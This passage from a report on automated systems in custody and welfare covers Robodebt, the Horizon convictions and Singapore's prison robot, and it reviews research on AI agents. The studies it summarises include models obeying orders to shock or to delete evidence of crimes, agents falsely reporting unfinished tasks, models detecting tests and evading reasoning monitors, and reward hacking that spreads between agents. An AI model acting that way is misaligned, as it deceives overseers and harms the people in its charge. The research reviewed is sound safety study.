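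Operators can also avoid repeating the weak research. Donnelly described a design in which everyone eventually gets a new system but some get it later. A trust with 20 wards could introduce an agent on ten chosen at random, then compare injuries, staff visits and patients' own accounts with those on the other ten. If staff visits became less frequent on the first ten wards, the trust would find out before introducing the agent on the rest.

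## Robodebt: automated penalties without legal authority

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used software that could determine that a person owed the government money and add a penalty, whereas Oxevision leaves any use of coercion to staff. Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and sent false demands to hundreds of thousands of people. Before it began, government lawyers had warned that its method might be unlawful.

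Robodebt's software compared two figures and did some division. It was not an AI agent, but it reached the fourth level on the five-level scale of AI functions, where a system makes decisions, and it issued demands that people on low incomes could hardly refuse.

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran it and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, while Social Services handled welfare policy and law. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

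### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office recorded only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. Human Services compared those records with the earnings people had reported. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces Holmes's description of this process.

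Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next 13. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. Averaging then gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights.

The table works out her debt under a simplified, hypothetical benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

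| | What happened | What averaging showed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

A 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to A$6,077.50, although she owed nothing.

Averaging would not have harmed her if she had earned the same amount all year, or if her employer had given the right dates. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

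Officials had rarely used averaging before, and then usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real earnings. They had evidence that it was unreliable without such confirmation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis by Human Services in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount. That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from using averages alone to demand money.

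### Recipients had to prove the software wrong

Before Robodebt, compliance officers had to establish that a debt existed. They read the person's file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients were given an income figure and had to disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Nobody had told them to keep their payslips that long. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department could have demanded the same documents itself.

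This reversal of the burden of proof mattered most when people did not reply. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Someone who has moved house or is seriously ill may not answer a letter, but Robodebt relied on the average when it got no reply. Holmes concluded that, at full scale, about 60 per cent of cases could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Officials drafted a brief about the pilot for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

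The penalty had even less basis than the debt. It was lawful only if the person had failed to report a change in income, and later internal legal advice seems to have assumed that a debt calculated by averaging income proved this. The same guess was therefore used as evidence both that a person owed money and that they had broken the rules.

Human Services defended averaging as a last resort that used the best available evidence. That was a poor defence, since the department often lacked better evidence only because it had decided not to ask for it.

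### Taking staff out and putting some back

The scheme initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Human Services had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, according to Information Age, so investigating them all this way would have taken about 29 years. The plan was to put nearly the whole process online and, if possible, involve no staff.

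The shortage of investigators had unintentionally limited the harm a mistake could do. Even if they had all misunderstood the law in the same way, they could have wronged at most 30,000 people a year. Different officers would probably also have made different mistakes, and some would have noticed that a recipient's payslips contradicted the average, whereas the software applied one faulty rule to everyone.

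Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about Robodebt with her supervisor in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. Holmes found that the department head failed to engage with her concerns. Another worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts, and that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

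After heavy public criticism, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, introduced a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging. The department still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts over the next three financial years. A manual check by an employee who has been told to use averaging can catch typing errors, but it cannot make the method lawful.

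Holmes called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. That is convincing for the online system that started in July 2016, but staff had already been averaging incomes by hand under the same scheme for a year, and the scheme continued for more than two years after the manual step. Officials chose the wrong rule, and automation made it much more damaging.

A modern AI agent could have done the investigators' work by writing to employers, reading the payslips and entering the real income for each fortnight. That would have removed the main practical excuse for averaging. But an agent told to average income and meet a savings target could equally have issued the false debts faster.

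### How the government collected the money

If people still on benefits did not arrange repayment within 28 days, Human Services automatically deducted money from their payments. It could also take money from former recipients' tax refunds, wages and bank accounts, using legal orders that its systems mostly generated automatically. It could ban some debtors from leaving Australia.

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had agreed to a payment plan, but in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. This left her unable to afford medical care for her sick daughter, Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports.

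The department also hired private debt collectors and paid them commission on the money they recovered. Like G4S at Brook House, which lost money when it upheld complaints, the collectors had a financial reason not to examine closely whether people had been treated fairly. The department told the collectors to warn people about the severe measures it could take.

Files could carry a marker for vulnerable people, but officials decided to ignore some markers, including the one for released prisoners. One man's file had no marker, although Centrelink knew he had reported suicidal thoughts. He later died by suicide. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. Holmes was confident there had been more such deaths but accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

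These are the main figures from the commission's report.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| People repaid | About 381,000 |
| Money repaid | A$746 million |
| Debts written off | A$1.751 billion |
| Savings the government had budgeted for | A$4.772 billion |
| Savings it made | A$406 million |
| Cost of running and winding up the scheme | A$971 million |
| Net cost to the government | A$565 million |

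An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Fewer people were repaid because not everyone had paid.

### Where the legal warnings stopped

Officials had many chances to learn that averaging was unlawful. The table follows the Attorney-General's Department's summary of Holmes's findings.

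| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Human Services removed references to averaging from its proposal |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice | The permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had the work stopped |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, but kept averaging |
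| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme at a conference | Campbell received a summary that evening and took no action |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice | Social Services paid for it but never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors thought a recipient who was suing had good prospects | Human Services took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
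| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave his opinion on averaging | The minister learned of it five weeks later, and averaging alone ceased to be enough to raise a debt in November |

The first warning should have ended the scheme or sent it to Parliament for a change in the law. Instead, the proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 included an assurance of "no change to how income is assessed". Ministers who had not followed its development were unlikely to notice the problem.

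The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, came close to exposing the lack of legal authority in early 2017 by asking Social Services for its legal advice. The department left the 2014 advice out of its first reply, then sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the proposal. The head of Social Services also assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme complied with the law, without checking what advice his own department held. The Ombudsman gave this assurance substantial weight in a report that both departments later cited to defend the scheme.

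The March 2017 tribunal ruling shows how little an individual appeal can do about a faulty rule. Tribunal member Terry Carney told Human Services to recalculate one person's debt from real fortnightly pay records. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite the ruling, and Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about it. The department could lose a case, correct that person's debt and keep sending the same demands to everyone else.

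Diffused responsibility explains some of this. One department knew the law and the other ran the scheme, and lawyers let the officials who had requested legal advice decide what to do with it. But it doesn't explain the reply to the Ombudsman, which Holmes found was deliberately misleading. Clearer lines of responsibility make it easier to identify who lied, but they don't stop people from lying.

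### The corruption findings of March 2026

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts. A retired High Court judge reconsidered the matter, and a deputy commissioner then led an investigation.

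On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people it investigated had not (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared Campbell; Annette Musolino, a Human Services lawyer; Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official; and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who was social services minister when Cabinet considered the scheme.

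The two investigations disagreed about Withnell and Morrison. Holmes thought Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) was not satisfied of this in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), because colleagues might have persuaded him by then that no new law was necessary. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry, while the NACC decided that he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice. The NACC was deciding only whether particular conduct was corrupt, so clearing someone did not mean that they had done their job well.

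The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Both had made important admissions to its investigators, but a criminal court could not admit them, and without them a jury could reasonably have doubted what the two had known or intended. The NACC's powers to compel answers helped it establish what happened but made some of the best evidence unusable in a prosecution.

The government released the sealed chapter the next day and said all the investigations arising from it were finished. At Abu Ghraib, the army imprisoned low-ranking soldiers, while senior officers mostly received no more than a reprimand or demotion. The Robodebt inquiries did identify senior people, even though responsibility was spread across many people, but the main consequence for the two whom the NACC found corrupt may be damage to their reputations.

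### Regulation since the royal commission

The government counted 56 recommendations from Holmes and accepted them all, at least in principle. Two concern automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework that would give people a clear route to seek review and let outside experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making.

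Progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions, with very uneven safeguards. The department closed a public consultation in January 2025 but was still consulting in September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes a bill that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced that month to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. Australia therefore still lacks a general law on automated government decisions, whereas European law already limits some of them.

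A smaller change affects how officials prepare new laws. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, tells departments that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision itself. This would force officials to ask earlier whether they have that authority. But Parliament can authorise a bad rule. If it had approved averaging in 2015, the woman in the example would still have received a bill for A$6,077.50 and would have found it harder to challenge.

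Carney, whose ruling Human Services had disregarded, later examined whether the reforms would prevent another Robodebt. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* concludes that they protect individual rights better and show some promise against systemic harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such harm. For example, a new right of appeal does not reduce the pressure for savings that drove Robodebt.

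### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

A similar reversal of the burden of proof occurred in British courts. Between 1999 and 2015, they reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

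Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster whose accounts showed a false shortfall therefore had to cast doubt on software she could not inspect. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

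The presumption remains in place. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which the ministry lists as closed with no outcome, asked for views on changing it. The ministry worries that making prosecutors prove every device reliable would slow trials. That is a fair concern about simple equipment, but it need not mean keeping the presumption for complex software. Probable Futures, an academic project, proposes putting the burden on the prosecution and scrutinising complex probabilistic systems more than regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

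Such a reform would have helped the subpostmasters much more than Robodebt's victims. Horizon recorded money wrongly, so a proper test of the software could have revealed the fault. Robodebt did its division correctly, and a technician could honestly have said that the program worked as designed. Exposing its faults also required someone to ask whether the design was lawful and whether an average was any evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight.

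Both kinds of error could affect someone in custody. If an AI agent's log is the only evidence that a prisoner threatened an officer, the prisoner will have no practical way to show that the agent misheard him. Changing the rule for criminal trials might not help him, because prisons decide many punishments at internal hearings.

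## Experiments with AI agents as guards and in teams

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo paid male students to play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. Zimbardo concluded that the role of guard was enough to make ordinary young men cruel, without anyone telling them to be. The Stanford prison experiment became a standard explanation of prison abuse, and the Schlesinger panel drew on it when examining Abu Ghraib.

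Later evidence undermined that conclusion. The researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archive and reported in 2019 that Zimbardo's team had given the guards instructions on how to treat prisoners. In one recording, the student acting as warden pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison, broadcast by the BBC in 2002, without coaching the guards. Those guards were uneasy about their power and never united, and the prisoners overthrew them. Each study involved a single small group of men, so neither can show how guards usually behave. Together they suggest that giving people the role of guard is not enough to make them abusive, and that what the people in charge ask of them matters.

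### Language models as guard and prisoner

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), an early AI study, used the setting of the Stanford prison experiment. One language model played a guard and another a prisoner, and they exchanged 19 messages. The guard's goal was always to keep order, while the prisoner's was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape.

The team tested five models: Llama 3, Orca 2, Command R, Mixtral and Mistral. They paired an abusive or respectful guard with a rebellious or peaceful prisoner, or gave neither a personality. In some runs they told both agents that the conversation was part of a research study, and in some they warned them that it might turn abusive. They ran each of the 200 resulting scenarios ten times, for 2,000 conversations. Mixtral and Mistral usually failed to stay in role, so the analysis covers 993 usable conversations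 from the other three models. Software scored each message for toxic language.

The guard's personality had the largest effect on toxicity. By the published estimates, telling the guard to be abusive instead of respectful raised the share of toxic messages by about 38 percentage points, while making the prisoner rebellious instead of peaceful raised it by about 8. The prisoner's goal, the statement about research and the warning about risks made little difference. Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a stated personality, so assigning the roles alone could lead these models to produce abuse.

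The paper also reports that a peaceful prisoner provoked slightly more abuse than one with no stated personality. The design cannot support this, because prisoners with no stated personality were paired only with guards who had none either, so any difference could have come from the prisoner's personality or the guard's.

The finding about oversight is poor evidence about how an agent would behave under an independent monitor. The agents learned only that researchers were studying them, in a statement that also mentioned the Stanford experiment. Nothing in it suggested that anyone would stop an abusive guard.

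The abuse also developed differently from that at Abu Ghraib, which escalated over weeks. In most of the conversations with persistent abuse, it either stayed level or peaked in the first few messages and then declined. Each conversation involved only two programs and 19 messages, which left no time for cruelty to become routine and no colleagues to copy it from.

### Models under orders

Many later experiments test obedience instead. They copy Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and 65 per cent of them continued to the highest level.

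In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 openly available models in the volunteer's role. The setup had 12 shock buttons, and a scripted experimenter insisted up to five times when a model refused. Each model went through the experiment 30 times in each of eight conditions.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock, but they are describing each model's worst run. In the plainest condition, eight of the 11 models gave the final shock in at most one of 30 runs. The other three gave it in 15, 20 and 28 runs.

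| Condition | Runs that reached the final shock, out of 330 |
|---|---|
| Plain version | 65 |
| Experimenter threatens to shut the model down | 61 |
| Software presses every second button in the model's name | 101 |
| Software deletes the model's comments from its history | 105 |

Deleting the comments increased the number of final shocks, while the threat made almost no difference. With the comments deleted, a model's history showed the buttons it had pressed but not its objections. DeepSeek-V3 went from no final shocks to 18 out of 30, and a small Gemma model from 15 to 30, so these two account for most of the increase. Operators often trim an agent's history to save money, so a custodial agent that objected to a man's segregation might have no record of its objection a few hours later.

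Some refusals disappeared because of a formatting rule. The software required each reply to start with one of two fixed words, and models sometimes broke this rule when they refused. The software then discarded the reply and prompted the model again, and the model might comply the second time. Testing the model alone would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the software around the model.

Commercial models obeyed more often in another version of the experiment. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes 80 runs with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The model went on to the highest shock in 79 per cent of the runs. When asked afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones.

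When a model refused because it was an AI, Ben-Zion's team told it to imagine that it was human. This changes the question from whether to shock someone to what a person in Milgram's laboratory would do, which psychology textbooks already describe. By contrast, Kimi K2.5 never gave the final shock in its 240 runs for Pihlakas and Dagohoy.

Rank has a smaller effect than these results might suggest. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play superiors and subordinates in 14 pairs of jobs, such as police captain and lieutenant. One agent then asked the other for something that models are supposed to refuse. GPT-5 complied with 5.2 per cent of these requests from subordinates and 7.4 per cent from superiors. The other five models also complied more often with superiors. Vijjini told Science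 News that the models were copying the dynamics of human conversations (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*).

Some of the requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the study provides little evidence about orders to hurt someone. Still, GPT-5's difference would mean 22 more lapses for every 1,000 improper requests, and anyone can type a false rank into a message.

Other researchers have given agents power over one another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) includes case studies of agents that exploited unequal power and misled others. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents trained for step-by-step reasoning joined the other group and took advantage of it.

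An agent that keeps records has a less visible kind of power. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether agents would follow instructions to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime. The Chinese model GLM 4.7 did so in all ten runs, and in nine its written reasoning showed awareness of what it was concealing. At Brook House, officers hid an assault by not filing a form. An obedient agent in charge of the files could also delete forms and footage that others had supplied.

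### What role-play can and cannot show

A role-play experiment can show that a model is able to produce a guard's insults or obey a harmful order, and which instructions make this more likely, but not how often a deployed agent would do the same. In Campedelli's experiment, the agents could not lock a door, and the prisoner was another program. A model may also treat the scene as fiction and play the guard as brutal to make the character convincing.

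Models can sometimes tell that a situation is artificial. Developers report this in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the model telling testers that it thought they were testing it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

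A model may behave well only for the test, as staff at Muckamore probably did for inspectors. In a mock prison, it may also behave worse than it would in a real one, because a model that recognises the Stanford experiment may act cruelly to fit the story. Good and bad results are therefore both weak evidence of how safe an agent would be on a real wing.

Experiments with real tools avoid part of this problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted control of a computer for two weeks, while 20 researchers made friendly and hostile requests. The paper documents ten vulnerabilities and six kinds of safe behaviour. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. The equivalent on a psychiatric ward would be a falsified observation record.

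### Diffused responsibility in AI teams

The choice of model affects how an AI agent behaves, but choosing a well-behaved model may not be a sufficient safeguard. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as purchasing chatbots that had to obey a regulation. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by up to 46 percentage points between models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. But *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which studied agents with authority over resources, suggests that failures may depend less on the model than on the institution around it.

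The best evidence that the institution matters comes from comparing how the same model behaves alone and in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

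In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided whether to treat or discharge intensive care patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

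Teams made a more dangerous choice than single agents did, and their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points with the two weaker models.

This pattern partly reversed on a second task, in which the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than the single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will do on one job from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on another job.

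Srinivasan and colleagues then had another Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm when they did. Across the five models, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. Sergeant Davis had likewise said nothing at Abu Ghraib because he assumed the wing was someone else's responsibility. The statistics do not prove that the missed steps caused the teams' worse results, since a team that skipped the test may have been careless in other ways, and the link was clear for only one model on the news task.

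The team also tried several ways of closing the gap on the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not reliably help |
| Every coder is told they are responsible for safety | Did not reliably help |
| Coders must refer safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably help |
| Group chat for all nine agents | Partly helped two models |
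| Manager writes a safety document first | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change anyone's work | Worked well for three of the five models |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Closed the gap most reliably |

Making everyone responsible for safety failed, but giving one agent both the responsibility and the power to carry it out mostly worked. This fits Dennis Thompson's advice to name overseers in advance. A set of consulting assignments, some of them unethical, such as helping a client get around sanctions, produced similar results. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

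All of these agents ran on Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the sepsis task, the safer program treated more people, but a prison safety lead told to prevent violence could do so by segregating more people, unless the lead was equally responsible for harm to prisoners.

There is little evidence that hidden chains of command make AI teams worse. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five agents that had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. Fukui reports that hidden coordination made agents more "dissociated", but that measure combines keyword counts with the share of messages that agents kept private, which is weak evidence of what goes on inside a model. When the groups reviewed a software plan,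 every group found at least one of the three planted errors, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents in a team can also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them using the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and required them to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

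When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record did not receive it, 4 out of 68 cheated. The sentence accurately described the procedure, and nobody had written it to encourage cheating.

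Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When the record showed that an audit had overturned the decision to accept a cheat and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the record how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. The same code spread more when the record marked it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. The second is also plausible, because many agents copied code that the record marked as rejected.

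In custody, the greater risk would be that agents treat acceptance as permission, since they wouldn't need to learn from each other how to keep a cell door locked. If an official approved one improper segregation by mistake, it could become a precedent for every agent that reads the file.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning when the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was already labelled as accepted.

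Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

It is unclear how long the effect lasts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in another experiment, among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting an agent between cases might limit the spread, but it would also erase whatever the agent had learned about the people in its charge.

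One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This is encouraging, but it doesn't justify trusting every model from the same developer. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These were all programming problems, and cheating on them hurt nobody, so models might be more reluctant to copy an act that injures a prisoner. But the agents had a target they could not meet honestly, like the Essex ward staff who did not have time to make all their observations. An agent that must log 40 room checks an hour but can complete only 30 has the same reason to log false checks, and other agents could follow its example.

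Agents have also inferred permission outside such experiments. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

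## Prison robots in Singapore and automated security classification in Michigan

Unlike the agents in these experiments, a robot that the Singapore Prison Service showed to reporters on 3 September 2026 can hurt a real prisoner, although an officer has to trigger its weapons from a control room. The service announced a three-month trial starting in October. The Michigan Department of Corrections was due on 1 December to start testing software that helps set each prisoner's security level. Neither system is an AI agent, but both are closely involved in decisions about coercion, and each department introduced its system in response to rising violence.

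### What the Singapore robot does by itself

The robot is called PROTECT, short for Prisons Robot To Eradicate Conflicts and Threats. It is 157 centimetres tall and weighs 510 kilograms. The prison service developed it with HTX, a government technology agency, and planned to put one in each of three unnamed prisons.

While prisoners are in the yard, PROTECT drives itself along a preset route. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用 可远程喷刺激性喷雾应对冲突* (2026), the robot sends a control centre live video and sound, including from places that fixed cameras miss, and raises an alarm if someone tampers with it. Officers who see a fight can give orders through the robot. If prisoners disobey a lawful order, an officer can remotely switch on a long-range acoustic device, bright lights meant to distract them, or pepper spray. The spray reaches five metres. According to Mujibah's *Robots to be deployed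 to stop fights in Singapore prisons* (2026), the robot would use it for about 20 seconds before officers arrive.

Some press coverage made the robot sound more independent than it is. GDN Online called the machines "autonomous security robots", and a photo caption in Mujibah's article credited PROTECT with detecting fights. But the prison service told reporters that the robot could not yet detect an incident and act on it by itself. Its AI recognises people and steers around obstacles. At the September demonstration, someone was controlling it remotely when it drove through a plastic chair, stopped, and sprayed water at two officers pretending to fight.

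On the five-level scale of AI functions, PROTECT is therefore at the second level, which covers watching and alerting. It barely qualifies, because the only alert anyone has described is about tampering. Software that detected a fight and called an officer would also be at the second level. If it also recommended using the spray, it would be at the third. If it sprayed unless an officer cancelled within a few seconds, it would be at the fifth, even though the prison service could truthfully say that a human was involved.

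The robot already has a camera and a spray, so a software update might be enough to make that change. Singapore also plans more capable machines. CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* (2026) reports a 2028 target for introducing humanoid robots, whose tasks would include searching cells.

The prison service said it would review the trial before deciding whether to use the robots more widely. By early December, it did not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the trial had begun.

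### Using force from a control room

The assault rate in Singapore's prisons rose 41 per cent in 2025, from 54.4 to 76.7 per 10,000 prisoners. The prison service attributed this partly to more young offenders and more people awaiting trial. It also argues that officers in the yard have to watch for danger while answering prisoners' questions and requests, so a robot that did some of the watching would leave them more time for rehabilitation.

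A faster response could prevent serious injuries, since a man on the ground can be badly hurt in the time it takes an officer to cross a yard. An officer who is not in danger may also decide more calmly and find that a spoken order is enough.

But an officer in a control room has less to go on than one at the scene. The man losing a fight often cannot obey an order to stop, and pepper spray will hit him as well as his attacker. On a screen, a third prisoner pulling the two apart may look like he is joining in. Distance also removes a small restraint on using the spray, since an officer standing nearby is likely to breathe some of it.

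Pepper spray also does not always work. In CBS News' *Michigan launches "safe prisons" initiative amid growing assaults and concerns* (2026), Byron Osborn, who leads the Michigan officers' union, complained that the state's prisons had come to depend too much on tasers and chemical agents, and called for more hands-on training. If the spray fails, officers still have to go in, and the people they face may be angrier and unable to see.

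Force used remotely should be easier to investigate than the assault at Brook House, where officers did not file a form, because the robot films the scene and its software could log who triggered the spray and when. But Muckamore showed that such recordings protect people only if someone outside the control room watches them.

The trial will probably reveal little about safety. If each of the three prisons holds 1,000 people, all three together would have about six assaults in three months at the 2025 rate, some of them indoors. A drop to three could easily be chance. The prison service could learn more by publishing how often officers triggered each device, what the prisoners were doing at the time, and who was injured.

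### Earlier prison robots

In 2012 South Korea tried patrol robots at a prison in Pohang. Their designers wanted them to recognise signs of violence or self-harm, which is more than PROTECT can do now, and to let officers talk to prisoners remotely. The designers did not intend the robots to use force.

Cobb County, Georgia, tested robots in its jail in 2024. Pullen, an American law student, describes a pilot of this kind at an understaffed Georgia county jail, where six-foot robots patrolled at night. Neither the Korean nor the Cobb County trial seems to have led to a published evaluation or widespread use. That may mean the robots were not worth the money, but without published results other prison services cannot learn why.

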